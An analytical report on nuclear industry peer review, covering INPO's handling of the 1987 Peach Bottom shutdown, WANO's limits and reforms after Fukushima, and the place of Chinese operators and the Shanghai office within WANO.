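On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned this from six General Electric engineers, not from an INPO evaluation. The utility had put the engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. They told its managers what was going on and, when that failed, told the NRC. In the utility's own interviews afterwards, staff described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

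INPO was more effective after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric removed managers and operators at Peach Bottom and argued that the problem was confined to the plant. Pate disagreed. In August he told the board's committee that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. A five-person industry panel, which INPO formed at the chief executive's request, reached the same conclusion.

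The company took that argument to the NRC anyway, at a public meeting in September. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked its executives, and a spokesman said it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987)). INPO evaluated the plant again that month and put it back in the lowest grade. In October, by Pate's account, the chief executive asked the INPO team why it was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December the chief operating officer resisted letting INPO read the interviews about sleeping operators, but gave way after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

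In the January letter Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at head office appeared to have suffered any consequences. The criticism had been private for three years. Pate now sent copies for every board member and asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and the NRC's senior managers, all of whom could hurt the company.

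When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he said that it raised no new substantive issues but that management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988).

Peer pressure doesn't deserve full credit for this outcome. INPO had correctly diagnosed the plant's problems more than two years before the shutdown but had not got the company to fix them. The executives left only after the reactors had been idle for about ten months, at considerable cost. State officials had objected to the company charging customers for replacement power, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) had directed it to cut the energy costs it was passing on. The NRC was also still considering penalties, and that July *Proposed Enforcement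 Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) recommended them against both the company and the individual shift workers.

INPO added something the regulator's order could not by telling the board that it had to change the company's leadership as well as the plant's staff, even if the NRC would have accepted less. But the board was slow to listen, and by the time it did, the NRC had already shut down the reactors.

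### What WANO can do

Like INPO, WANO gives plants a confidential rating, expects the chief executive at the exit meeting and sends a team back to check the corrections. INPO also shows chief executives one another's ratings, but there is no public evidence that WANO does. If it did, the effect would probably be weaker than in the United States, where executives share a regulator and an insurer and meet each other regularly. The head of a state-owned utility may care a great deal about his own government's opinion and much less about that of a utility on another continent.

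WANO also lacks the insurance link. Its confidentiality prevents an arrangement like INPO's with NEIL across its whole membership, though individual insurers can still choose to ask an operator for its report.

There is also no world regulator, only national ones, and some are much stronger than others. Since the operator normally decides whether its regulator sees the report, a WANO finding is most likely to get results where the regulator is already strong, although plants with weak regulators need outside criticism more.

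These differences can apply even when the visits are identical. INPO's evaluations of American plants now take the form of WANO peer reviews, according to INPO's part of the 2026 report. Such a visit in Illinois can lead to an INPO grade and a report that NEIL reads, while the same visit in most other countries leads to a report for the operator and WANO.

INPO also has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of some 375, including people on loan from member companies, which is a lot for a single country's industry. Place told Gallier that INPO's different staffing and resources gave it more capabilities than WANO, and that INPO was helping WANO adopt its own kind of continuous monitoring.

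There is no publicly known case of WANO expelling an operator. Felgate (2011) said in *Post-Fukushima WANO* that every commercial operator was a member by then, 22 years after the association began. Expulsion would make little sense, because WANO would lose access to the plant that worried it most and the operator could keep running the plant as long as its government allowed.

So WANO mostly has to rely on operators wanting to know what is wrong. Many do, and may not need to be forced. At the Ohi plant in Japan, managers had put a lot of time into modifications and new procedures to satisfy the rules introduced after Fukushima. They hadn't noticed that this had worsened both safety during shutdowns and the staff's work. According to WANO, a review team pointed this out in 2015 and the managers made changes. WANO chose this story to advertise its reviews, so it doesn't show how often they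 succeed. But it is a believable example of a review working without much pressure, because the managers already wanted a safe plant.

Getting a company to act is harder when its executives repeatedly reject the criticism, as Philadelphia Electric's did. INPO could go to the company's board, its insurer and a regulator that could shut it down. WANO can go to the chief executive, and perhaps to colleagues whose opinion he values, but after that it depends on people in the operator's own country.

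### Did INPO make American plants safer?

American plants certainly improved. According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. The total radiation dose to workers and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

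These are before-and-after figures, and they come from the organisation whose success they are meant to show. Output is also only an indirect measure of safety, although frequent breakdowns give operators more chances to make a mistake.

The bigger difficulty is that there are no plants without INPO to compare them with, because every American company with a nuclear plant joined and stayed. Meanwhile, the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, companies replaced unreliable equipment, and operators gained experience. INPO itself partly attributes the drop in leaks to new steam generators.

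Deregulation also changed the industry. Starting in the late 1990s, almost half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mainly because plants had fewer and shorter outages. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) finds that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. Both studies compared reactors before and after the change, and used reactors that had not changed hands as a comparison group. There is no such group for measuring INPO's effect, because INPO covered the whole industry from the start.

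INPO's special visits to check particular kinds of equipment give slightly more specific evidence. Main generator failures that reduced plants' output or prolonged an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003, and unplanned shutdowns from generator problems rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. In 2004 INPO began visiting plants to examine their generators, and three years later it reported that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve. The claim is cautious and the numbers are very small, so the trend could have stabilised without the visits.

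The grades do not settle the question either, because INPO has raised its standards over time. Place said that since 2020 the industry had beaten INPO's annual targets for reducing events that could lead to more serious ones, but INPO chose those targets and decides which events count.

At least one serious failure has also occurred despite INPO's work. In 2002, more than twenty years after INPO was founded, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed it partly on a poor safety culture, which its evaluations are supposed to detect. Its response was thorough: it wrote recommendations for every American plant and sent teams to check what each had done about them.

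Still, informed outsiders have thought INPO worth copying. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling investigated the 2010 oil rig explosion. In *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report, it called for more effective government oversight but considered the industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture even more important. The commission thought oil companies could set up a self-policing body like INPO. In *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, Morse stressed that such a body would supplement government regulation.

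INPO probably helped. It told companies about one another's mistakes, and Peach Bottom shows that INPO's judgement of a plant's management could be better than the management's own. But nobody has shown how much of the improvement INPO caused, and it always worked alongside a regulator that could close plants.

### What WANO missed before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by WANO member TEPCO, and destroyed most of its emergency power supply. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted.

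WANO has not published its earlier reviews of TEPCO's plants, so outsiders cannot tell what its teams found or whether TEPCO acted on it. The reviews were likely to miss design flaws, however, because WANO's teams did not assess a plant's design. A team could have found that mechanics maintained the backup generators perfectly without asking whether a tsunami could reach them.

Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reported that WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted within weeks of the Fukushima accident that the industry had been overconfident. WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to the way plants operated, but not yet to their design. Safety reviews also often assumed that only one reactor at a site would have an accident.

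This failure differs from the one at Peach Bottom, where the reviewers saw the problem and the company wouldn't listen. Better grades or a stricter insurer would not have helped if nobody had asked about the tsunami. Peers are also badly placed to solve this problem, because reviewers from other nuclear companies may share their hosts' assumptions. If they all believe that two reactors will not fail at once, nobody on the team is likely to record that risk as a finding.

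### What changed after 2011

WANO set up a commission in April 2011, the month after the accident. According to Regaldo, its members were 15 chief executives, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted its five recommendations in Shenzhen, China. These became twelve projects. Prozesky's *Safety seven years on* describes an important change behind them. WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents, and now also wanted to help members limit the damage once one had begun. Its reviewers therefore started to look at operators' emergency plans.

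WANO says that it and its members completed all twelve projects. Prozesky was WANO's chief executive, and the 2018 article in Nuclear Plant Journal almost certainly relied on WANO's information too. The table lists the main changes and what is known about each.

| What WANO planned | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| A peer review every four years instead of six | WANO says it has "moved towards" this. There is no public list of reviews by which to check it. |
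| A corporate review of every member within six years | Nuclear Plant Journal reported a six-year cycle in 2018. |
| Some aspects of design | Teams check how the plant manages its safety features, but do not judge the reactor's design. |
| A grade for each plant | WANO was giving ratings by 2018. They are confidential. |
| Faster reporting of events and better emergency support | WANO says it has both. |
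| More openness | WANO relaunched its public website in June 2018, but its reviews are still confidential. |
| Internal assessments of the regional centres and London | Nuclear Plant Journal reported that WANO had set these up, with a thorough review every four years. |

People outside WANO's management have confirmed some of the changes. Kovynev, the Ukrainian reviewer, described the 2014 criteria and their lessons from Fukushima, and he had no evident reason to invent them. For most of the other changes, the public has only WANO's word. It is reasonable to believe WANO when it says that a rating or a corporate review exists, since hundreds of people at its member companies would know if that were false. It is much harder to check whether the reviews are good and whether every operator gets them on time.

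The design change is the most relevant to Fukushima, and it is narrow. A team may now notice that nobody has reconsidered the flood risk for twenty years, but the operator and its regulator still decide whether the sea wall is high enough.

TEPCO has since used WANO to examine its internal safety overseers. The overseers compared their work with WANO's guideline on such oversight, then discussed the results with visiting experts and during a corporate peer review. One of them told WANO in an interview that this revealed gaps in their training and in the quality of their reports.

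If one regional centre sends less demanding teams than the others, its members may get flattering reports for years and think they are doing well. An operator would have trouble seeing this from its own plant. The internal assessments now let WANO compare how its centres work and try to correct the problem. But WANO is assessing itself, under a board of executives from the companies it reviews, and it has not published the results.

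## What place do Chinese operators hold in WANO?

An operator's regional centre organises the reviews of its plants, checks the reports and keeps copies. Operators in most countries deal with one centre, but Chinese operators between them belong to all four of WANO's centres. WANO is also building up an office in Shanghai that may become a fifth.

### From two plants to a fifth of the membership

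China's first two nuclear plants entered service after WANO's founding. Chinese engineers designed Qinshan, which started up in December 1991. Daya Bay's two French reactors began commercial operation in August 1993 and February 1994. Both plants probably joined WANO early, but the exact dates are hard to establish. China had three power reactors running when its government produced the *National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998). The report describes how the plants, the department above them and the regulator each studied past events, and it lists WANO next to the IAEA as a source of lessons about human error.

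In 2002 Zack Pate placed China in WANO's Tokyo and Paris centres. The *WANO Map*, in a January 2006 edition kept by PNNL, an American national laboratory, marks Tianwan, the plant with Russian reactors, as a member of two centres, probably Moscow and Tokyo. By July 2022 WANO listed Tianwan's operator, Jiangsu Nuclear Power Corporation (JNPC), only under Moscow.

World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* (2019) named four Chinese members, all parent groups: CNNC, CGN, SPIC and China Huaneng Group. The companies that run their individual plants are also members, and they can join long before they have a reactor to run. According to WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* (2024), the Governing Board admitted three of these companies in the spring of 2021, one from the CNNC group (Zhangzhou) and two from CGN (Huizhou and Cangnan). A new plant has good reason to join early because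 it must request its pre-startup review well in advance.

In July 2022 the Chinese groups and their plant companies held 24 of WANO's 127 memberships. CNEA, the industry association, held another, bringing the total to 25, or about a fifth. This overstates China's presence a little, because one group can hold many memberships. The Tokyo Centre listed Taiwan Power Company as a member in the same list as CNNC. The Chinese government's 1998 report had left out the plants of what it called Taiwan province, so the shared list is a fair example of WANO avoiding a question that its members' governments could not settle.

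### One country, four centres

The table shows which WANO centres the Chinese plants belong to. It combines the 2022 list with more recent members from WANO's *Tokyo Centre*, *Paris Centre* and *Atlanta Centre*. The designs come mainly from a June 2025 map by WNTI (2025), a trade body for nuclear transport.

| Centre | Chinese group | Plants | Origin of the designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | CNNC | Qinshan, Fuqing, Hainan, Sanmen, Zhangzhou | Chinese, Canadian, American |
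| Moscow | CNNC, through JNPC | Tianwan | Russian, Chinese |
| Paris | CGN | Daya Bay and Ling Ao, Taishan, Yangjiang, Ningde, Fangchenggang, Hongyanhe, Lufeng, Huizhou, Cangnan | French, Chinese, American |
| Atlanta | SPIC and Huaneng | Haiyang, Shidao Bay, a demonstration plant | American, Chinese |

CGN belongs to WANO's Paris centre because it started with French reactors, but for most Chinese plants the choice of centre now depends more on the owner than on the reactor design. Sanmen and Haiyang both have the American AP1000, but Sanmen belongs to Tokyo with the rest of CNNC. Haiyang belongs to Atlanta, like its owner SPIC and Southern Nuclear, which runs the American AP1000s. Hualong One reactors are also split between centres, with CNNC's in Tokyo and CGN's in Paris. CGN also plans Chinese versions of the AP1000 at Lufeng, which will spread that family over three centres.

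Tianwan, which belongs to CNNC, is the exception. It joined WANO's Moscow Centre because of its Russian reactors and has stayed there even though two of its units are Chinese designs. China Daily's *WANO completes reviews of Leningrad and Tianwan plants* (2018) reported that the Moscow Centre organised the pre-startup review of Tianwan's fourth unit.

An operator can change centres. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) announced that the Ukrainian plant had received formal approval to leave the Moscow Centre after 33 years. Chinese plants could therefore move too, if they and WANO wanted it.

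The split between regional centres probably makes little difference to operating experience reports, which WANO sends to members in every region. It matters more for activities that a centre organises, such as reviews, support missions, workshops and meetings of plant managers. Haiyang's managers can meet their American counterparts as fellow members of the Atlanta Centre, while Sanmen's have to go through another region. Qinshan, which has two Canadian-designed reactors, is not in the Atlanta Centre with Canada's operators, but it shares the Tokyo Centre with South Korea, which has reactors of the same type.

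The arrangement benefits China as a whole because its engineers deal regularly with Japanese, Korean, French, Russian and American plants and, between them, see how all four centres work. But no regional centre sees the whole Chinese fleet. If rapid growth has left many Chinese plants short of experienced supervisors, for example, each centre will find this at a few plants and may not realise how common it is. WANO's London office could combine the findings. CNEA could do something similar within China, since it has a secondary affiliation with all four centres and runs its own peer reviews, but it can learn from WANO's confidential reports only if the operators share them.

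Plants in the same centre do not necessarily learn from one another either. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, compared how operators in Japan, China and South Korea use lessons from past events and train their staff. All three countries have the basic systems. But a lesson written for one plant often needs rewriting before it is useful at another, and differences in reactors, regulators and attitudes to sovereignty make sharing harder. The researchers suggest starting with a shared library of cases and joint training, where politics is least likely to interfere. They worked from published documents and could not show WANO's effect on performance, because so few review results are public.

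### Chinese governors

In May 2026 WANO listed two Chinese executives among the governors who represent its regional centres on the board. Zhang Yi, chairman of JNPC, represented the Moscow centre, and Zhengyu Zou, general manager of CNNP, represented the Tokyo centre.

The Moscow Centre's regional board almost certainly nominated Zhang to his seat. The regional chair and the head of the largest member get their seats automatically, but Moscow's largest member is Rosenergoatom, the Russian state operator, which is far larger than JNPC. So operators of Russian-designed plants chose a Chinese executive when they didn't have to. Zou could hold either Tokyo's seat for its largest member or its nominated seat.

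Two of the eleven regional governors listed come from Chinese operators. That is close to China's share of the membership and a little above its share of the reactors, but both men work for the CNNC group. CGN had no governor, although it has one of the biggest fleets in the Paris Centre. EDF, the French state utility, has an even bigger fleet and holds one Paris seat, and the nominated seat went to a Czech executive. SPIC and Huaneng had no governor from the Atlanta Centre.

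China also has a role in WANO's management. Chen Hua, the director of the Shanghai office, is on the executive leadership team with the directors of the four regional centres, although Shanghai is not yet a regional centre. The team draws up the long-term plan and runs WANO day to day.

It is less clear whether a Chinese executive has ever been WANO's president, a post separate from the chairmanship. In May 2026 the president was Tomoaki Kobayakawa, the head of TEPCO. Duncan Hawthorne held the post in 2014, according to WANO, and Nikolay Sorokin held it when the association reported on 2021. None of the three is Chinese. However, TEPCO co-hosted the 2026 general meeting. If the host usually supplies the president, a Chinese executive may have held the post before WANO's members met in Shenzhen. That was almost certainly the 2011 general meeting, because the members adopted the post-Fukushima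 commission's recommendations there, and WANO (2015) dates the committee that supervised the resulting projects to 31 January 2012.

### From Hong Kong to Shanghai

WANO opened its first office in China in 2012, in Hong Kong, for pre-startup reviews. After Fukushima, WANO decided that every new reactor needed such a review, and 25 of the 63 reactors then under construction were in mainland China. According to World Nuclear News' *New team for nuclear startup reviews*, Jean-Marie Baggio led an international team of reviewers on loan, with experience from London and the four regional centres. The article suggested that countries building their first plants, such as Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, might benefit most.

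The Shanghai project was more ambitious, and CNNC has given different accounts of who started it. CNNC (2017) wrote that it and WANO came up with the idea together in 2013 because the Chinese industry was growing so fast. CNNC's *China to contribute more power to global nuclear safety* (2018) described the proposal as "initiated and organized by CNNC". After the members had voted, a company statement reposted as World-Energy's *CNNC* (2020) credited WANO with starting the project and said that CNNC had "actively responded". WANO wanted the office because it needed reviewers near the new reactors, and CNNC wanted it to gain more influence. CNNC presented the project as part of Xi Jinping's call for China to take an active part in global governance, and said that central ministries and Shanghai's city government supported it.

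According to CNNC, WANO's board met in Paris on 22 June 2017 and unanimously approved a fifth regional centre, which the members were due to confirm that October. The deciding vote came on 21 February 2019, at a General Assembly in South Africa, where the members approved a branch office rather than the regional centre CNNC had announced. The office would have about 40 people under London's control and would later become a support centre. A support centre would still answer to London but would have enough skilled staff to help the other regions. Shanghai could become a regional centre with the same standing as Paris or Tokyo only in a third phase, which would require another vote by the members at an extraordinary general meeting, according to China Daily's *WANO's members vote to establish a new Branch Office and Support Centre*.

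Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told World Nuclear News that the office would be "international, independent, technology agnostic and capable of carrying out all WANO functions". He stressed the first two most because he thought reviews are better when reviewers have different views. In their joint statement, the Chinese members promised to support the office and share their experience but did not repeat those words. WANO has not published any rule that defines these terms, such as a minimum share of foreign staff. The members can still enforce the condition by refusing to approve the third phase.

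CNNC called the vote unanimous. Jacques Régaldo, WANO's chairman, spoke of "overwhelming support", so a few members may have voted against or abstained.

The office had completed its legal registration by April 2020. Dalton (2020) reported in *Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office* that its director was Joel Bohlmann, with three deputies, one each from SPIC, CGN and CNNP. The pandemic then stopped WANO from moving people to Shanghai and from training the new staff at the regional centres.

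It also meant that almost nobody could enter China to do a review. Ingemar Engkvist, Prozesky's successor, told Peachey in *Nuclear power plant safety* that the Shanghai staff made the visits instead, with support from the regional centres. WANO also changed its pre-startup reviews in other countries. It relied more on plants' self-assessments and on documents sent in advance, and formed teams from qualified staff already in the country. In some cases the plant's own simulator instructors watched the control-room crews during exercises that WANO had agreed. WANO considered the results effective, but with foreigners unable to attend, the reviews were clearly less independent than usual.

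Shanghai's leaders and Chinese nuclear executives attended the official opening in November 2021. That year the office prepared its first 11 lead reviewers for qualification, and several regional centres helped coach and assess them. The centres' involvement is a useful safeguard, because a new office that trained and approved its own reviewers could set lower standards without noticing.

CNEA joined WANO while Prozesky was chief executive, in the category for members that don't run plants. Under the agreement, Nuclear Engineering International reported, CNEA's main affiliation is with London until Shanghai becomes a full regional centre. The wording implies that this will happen, although the members have yet to vote on it.

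In March 2025 NucNet reported that WANO still planned a fifth centre in Shanghai, and World Nuclear News wrote that work on it was progressing when Tom Mitchell handed over the chairmanship. In May 2026 WANO's *Shanghai Office* described the office as a branch of WANO's London office, in the second of three phases, with 68 staff. That is more than the 40 originally planned but about half the Tokyo Centre's 130.

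WANO's members met again in Tokyo on 28–30 September 2026. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reported no vote on a fifth centre, so Shanghai is almost certainly still a support centre. CNNC will host the next general meeting in Shanghai in 2028. It had announced in 2017 that a meeting would be held there in 2021, but WANO postponed its general meeting that year. The 2028 meeting would be a natural occasion to vote on the third phase, but WANO has not said that it will.

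### A fifth centre for whom?

Régaldo, Prozesky and the Chinese companies all say that Chinese operators have become ordinary members and that WANO is opening an office where most of the new reactors are. A more critical interpretation is that the third phase will gather the Chinese plants into a centre where mainly Chinese staff review them. No WANO member or official appears to have made that criticism in public, but Prozesky probably would not have insisted on independence and an international staff unless someone was worried about losing them.

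Events so far mostly support the first view. Chinese plants belong to the same centres as everyone else's, and Chinese executives are on the board. Two reactors at Qinshan, in China, were also among the first volunteers when WANO began testing its new programme of closer monitoring in 2021, along with plants in the Netherlands, Armenia and South Korea.

The Shanghai office also works outside China. It is preparing to review Kalinin, a Russian plant, in November and December 2026, according to *Эксперт ВАО АЭС из Китая высоко оценил техническую базу учебно-тренировочного подразделения*, an article in the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda about the second preparatory visit. Wang Tingkui, the Chinese expert who made the visit and will lead the observation of control-room crews, praised the plant for having a separate simulator for each of its four reactors. The article reads like the plant's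 publicity, but there is little reason to doubt the plan. The second phase was supposed to produce an office that helps other regions, as this review would. The evidence that the office is international would be stronger if it also led reviews in France or Japan.

The second view concerns what would happen if Shanghai became a regional centre and every Chinese operator moved there. On the 2022 figures, Paris would lose ten members, Tokyo eight, Atlanta five and Moscow one. CNNC's and CGN's crews could then compare notes on the Hualong One within one centre, in their own language, and WANO would finally have a single office whose staff knew the whole Chinese fleet.

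A centre dominated by one country would have a precedent in the Atlanta Centre, where most members are American companies. INPO evaluates American plants, but its members include many separately owned companies, and an insurer and a strong regulator back it. The Chinese operators all answer to the state. A reviewer from CGN might be just as tough on a CNNC plant as a French reviewer would be, since the two companies are rivals, or might hesitate to embarrass another state company whose managers could one day be colleagues.

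The move would also change who sees the results. A full report on a CGN plant now goes to the regional centre in Paris, where people from other countries check it and can compare it with reports on European plants. After a move it would go to Shanghai. If most of the staff there came from Chinese companies, far fewer outsiders would know how a Chinese plant had done, and a lenient report would be harder to detect. WANO says the Shanghai staff speak 11 languages between them, but that doesn't show how many come from abroad. It could publish their nationalities, and those of the teams that review Chinese plants, without revealing anything about the plants.

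## What do reviews and scores of Chinese plants show?

WANO keeps its reviews of Chinese plants confidential, but China's *Seventh National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016) lists those that took place from 2013 to 2015. It also gives WANO performance figures and the number of reported events for every running reactor. This information comes from the plants and the government, so it isn't independent evidence, but it is detailed enough to test some of what Chinese companies say about their WANO scores.

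### Who reviews Chinese plants

The list contains 59 visits in three years.

| Reviewer | Visits | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WANO | 25 | New reactors before startup |
| CNNP and CGN, at their own plants | 24 | Maintenance shutdowns, safety culture, preparing to operate |
| CNEA, the industry association | 9 | Construction, human error, severe accidents |
| IAEA | 1 | Follow-up to an OSART mission at Hongyanhe |

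WANO made one of its 25 visits jointly with CNEA. Thirteen were pre-startup peer reviews, and only three were full reviews of running plants, one at Tianwan and two at Qinshan. The rest were four follow-ups, two corporate reviews and three narrower visits. Chinese plants had received 32 WANO reviews in total by the end of 2015, so at least two-thirds of them took place in these three years, when China was starting reactors very quickly.

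The list probably omits one visit, the pre-startup review of the first reactor at Changjiang, on the island of Hainan. The text of the seventh report mentions 22 WANO reviews and four follow-ups, a total of 26 visits, but the list has 25. The Changjiang reactor joined the grid in November 2015, and Smith's *CNNP establishes CPO team to improve Operator performance*, an article for WANO's Tokyo Centre, includes the plant's two reactors among those WANO had reviewed by March 2016.

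The dates also fit WANO's promise to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up halfway, at least at two well-established plants. One of the Qinshan plants had a follow-up in October 2013 and its next full review in the summer of 2015. Daya Bay had a follow-up in February 2014 and expected its next review in April 2016.

China has since presented further national reports in Vienna, in March 2023, according to CGTN's *China presents national report on nuclear safety to IAEA* (2023), and in April 2026. GMT8 Press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026), which covers the second presentation, reads like an official announcement. The number of new reactors gives a rough idea of how many reviews have taken place since 2015. China had 28 reactors in commercial operation at the end of 2015 and 60 in April 2026. Four of the 32 added reactors had already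 had their pre-startup reviews by the end of 2015. If WANO kept to its rule of one such review for every new reactor, it has carried out about 28 more in China since then, as well as regular reviews of running plants. This is an estimate, and only a few of those visits are publicly documented.

### Two published weaknesses

The seventh report names only two areas for improvement from all these WANO reviews. Plants did not analyse recurring events well enough, and managers were not strict enough on their plant rounds. The report doesn't identify which plants had these problems or how many did.

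The strengths it names are more varied. WANO's reviewers praised CNNP's public communication and its planning of maintenance shutdowns. They also praised one plant for stopping corrosion in copper tubes by making the cooling water more alkaline.

The typical events described in the report suggest that the reviewers were right about recurring events. In July 2014 jellyfish clogged the seawater intake at Hongyanhe, and two reactors shut down. In August 2015 sea cucumbers caused much the same problem for a reactor at Ningde. Marine animals also disrupted cooling at Fangchenggang, Ling Ao, Fuqing and Changjiang. The government concluded that plants had underestimated the risk and had no proper system for spotting a swarm in advance. The design made the problem worse because the water that washed animals off the filter screens carried them back to the intake, where the screens caught them again.

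In the other example, the computers that operators use to run the reactor failed at Fuqing in August 2014, at Fangjiashan on 17 December, and at Fuqing again nine days later. Each time the crew switched to a backup panel and restarted the system. The main cause was faulty software, which the operators later updated twice.

None of these events endangered anyone. All were rated 0 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs up to 7 for accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima. But six plants had trouble with sea creatures, and plants that share experience should catch such a pattern early. Some of the repeats may have happened while engineers were still working on a solution, so they don't prove that the plants ignored one another's reports.

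### China's domestic peer reviews

CNEA borrowed much of WANO's method for its own reviews. It trains reviewers, sends them to other companies' plants and returns later to check progress. In November 2014 a CNEA team spent two weeks on a comprehensive review of seven reactors at Qinshan, with a follow-up planned for September 2016. Both the length of the visit and the gap before the follow-up are close to WANO's practice.

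A committee under CNEA plans the visits on a five-year schedule, which it completed in 2013 for both running plants and plants under construction. According to the seventh report, the committee carried out 13 review campaigns from 2013 to 2015 and held five training sessions for reviewers in the same period. The list of visits includes only nine, or ten counting the joint visit, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

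CNEA also conducts peer reviews in areas where WANO does less, such as construction sites. Its criteria there cover the companies that build a plant as well as its future operator. At Fuqing in 2014, a team reviewed four reactors that were finished or under construction, and the preparations for two more before workers had poured the first concrete for either. A weakness in how a company manages its contractors is cheaper to correct at that point than a year before startup.

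CNEA is closer to the state than WANO is. After Fukushima, China's nuclear safety regulator asked CNEA to organise a peer review of plants' instructions for handling severe accidents and to propose changes. WANO keeps regulators at a distance so that staff will speak openly, whereas a plant manager under CNEA review may reasonably wonder who will hear about the results.

The joint WANO and CNEA review took place at Tianwan in September 2014. It lasted two weeks and covered 11 areas, including operations, maintenance, radiation protection and training. A joint review saves the plant from answering the same questions twice and lets Chinese reviewers practice alongside foreign ones. CNEA can then review plants on its own more often than WANO could. But its reviews are not independent of the Chinese industry, because the reviewers work for operators that are all state-owned.

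CNNP and CGN also review their own plants, and these reviews accounted for 24 of the 59 visits. Many covered a single subject, such as spare parts, document management or, in one case at Fuqing, foreign affairs. Chinese plants therefore get many reviews, but most of those by Chinese reviewers are inexpensive, narrow and internal. This approach is sensible, but the total number of reviews overstates how much outside scrutiny the plants get.

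### CNNP's control-room crews

The clearest public case of a Chinese company acting on WANO's findings is CNNP's work to improve its control-room crews. Between January 2014 and March 2016, WANO carried out pre-startup reviews of seven CNNP reactors, at Fangjiashan, Fuqing and Changjiang. The review teams watched crews respond to simulated faults and recorded areas for improvement. In 2016, CNNP set up a working group to raise operators' skills across all its plants.

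The group consisted of experts from the plants and CNNP's technical research institute. According to Smith, they met to compare WANO's observations and review each plant's corrective actions. They also ran training on controlling the chain reaction, responding to alarms and leading a shift. The group wrote a training guide for shift supervisors and a set of simulator exercises in which several accidents happen at once. It then began observing crews itself, at Sanmen in May 2016, Changjiang in August and Fuqing in November.

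This is a better response than seven plants each writing an action plan. If crews at several new plants had similar weaknesses, the cause was probably how CNNP trained them, and only the parent company could change that. CNNP also paid for the group, which is some evidence that it took the findings seriously.

Smith was the Tokyo Centre's communications manager, and his article does not include the findings or any later results. It also does not show whether CNNP would have set up the group without WANO, since a company with nine reactors under construction had good reason to worry about inexperienced crews. Still, the group's first task was to resolve WANO's areas for improvement, so the reviews at least shaped its work.

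CNNP's managers continued to praise this kind of help. In Nuclear Engineering International, Zhu Hy, a senior manager at CNNP, described WANO's support missions and reviews at Fuqing before the plant's fifth reactor, a Hualong One, started up. He called one activity, which aimed to improve shift supervisors' leadership, "timely and effective". His remarks first appeared in a WANO publication, where criticism would have been surprising.

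### Tianwan 4 and Tianwan 6

Two pre-startup reviews that WANO's Moscow Centre organised at Tianwan, less than three years apart, show how much a review team's make-up can vary.

The review of the fourth reactor ran from 25 June to 6 July 2018. The 12 reviewers came from Armenia, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States, according to China Daily. Russians and Ukrainians worked together on it four years after Russia annexed Crimea. The team interviewed staff, watched work and read documents on management, operations, maintenance, technical support, fire protection and radiation protection.

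Afterwards the operator, JNPC, promised to study the findings and, where necessary, correct problems before startup, but it did not publish the findings. The reactor entered commercial operation that December, three months earlier than expected, so the review caused no obvious delay. Either the team found no serious problems or JNPC dealt with them quickly.

The same article covered a WANO visit to a new reactor at the Leningrad plant in Russia, where the team leader, Jean-Marie Baggio, said publicly that he had seen real changes since the review six months earlier. Even one sentence like that from a reviewer is better evidence than a promise from the plant. There is no such statement about Tianwan 4.

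In January 2021, the pandemic kept foreign reviewers away from the sixth reactor, so Chinese experts reviewed it on site while WANO's international experts guided them online. World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor* reported that JNPC, the Moscow Centre and CNEA had agreed on the plan after talks in November and December. The review ran from 9 to 20 January, starting 11 days after the plant finished testing its systems at working temperature.

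Some parts of a review work well enough over video. An expert in Moscow can read a procedure, question a manager or watch a crew in the simulator. A plant tour is harder, because a remote reviewer sees only what the person with the camera chooses to film. A reviewer on site may notice an open pipe on the way to lunch and check the next room for others. People may also be less willing to talk about a problem when a colleague is holding the phone.

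The bigger loss was probably independence. The team on site included specialists from CNNC, CGN and SPIC. CNNC owned half of JNPC, and China Power Investment Corporation, which had become part of SPIC, owned another 30 percent, so some of the people inspecting the plant worked for its owners. CGN had no stake in it, and the online experts could challenge what they heard, though they could not inspect the plant in person.

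At the closing meeting, senior people from the Moscow Centre and CNEA praised the evaluators' skill. They had organised the review, so their praise was to be expected. The plant's next full review would be a fairer test. If a team on site found old problems that the remote reviewers should have seen, WANO would know what they had missed by working over video.

### How the WANO index works
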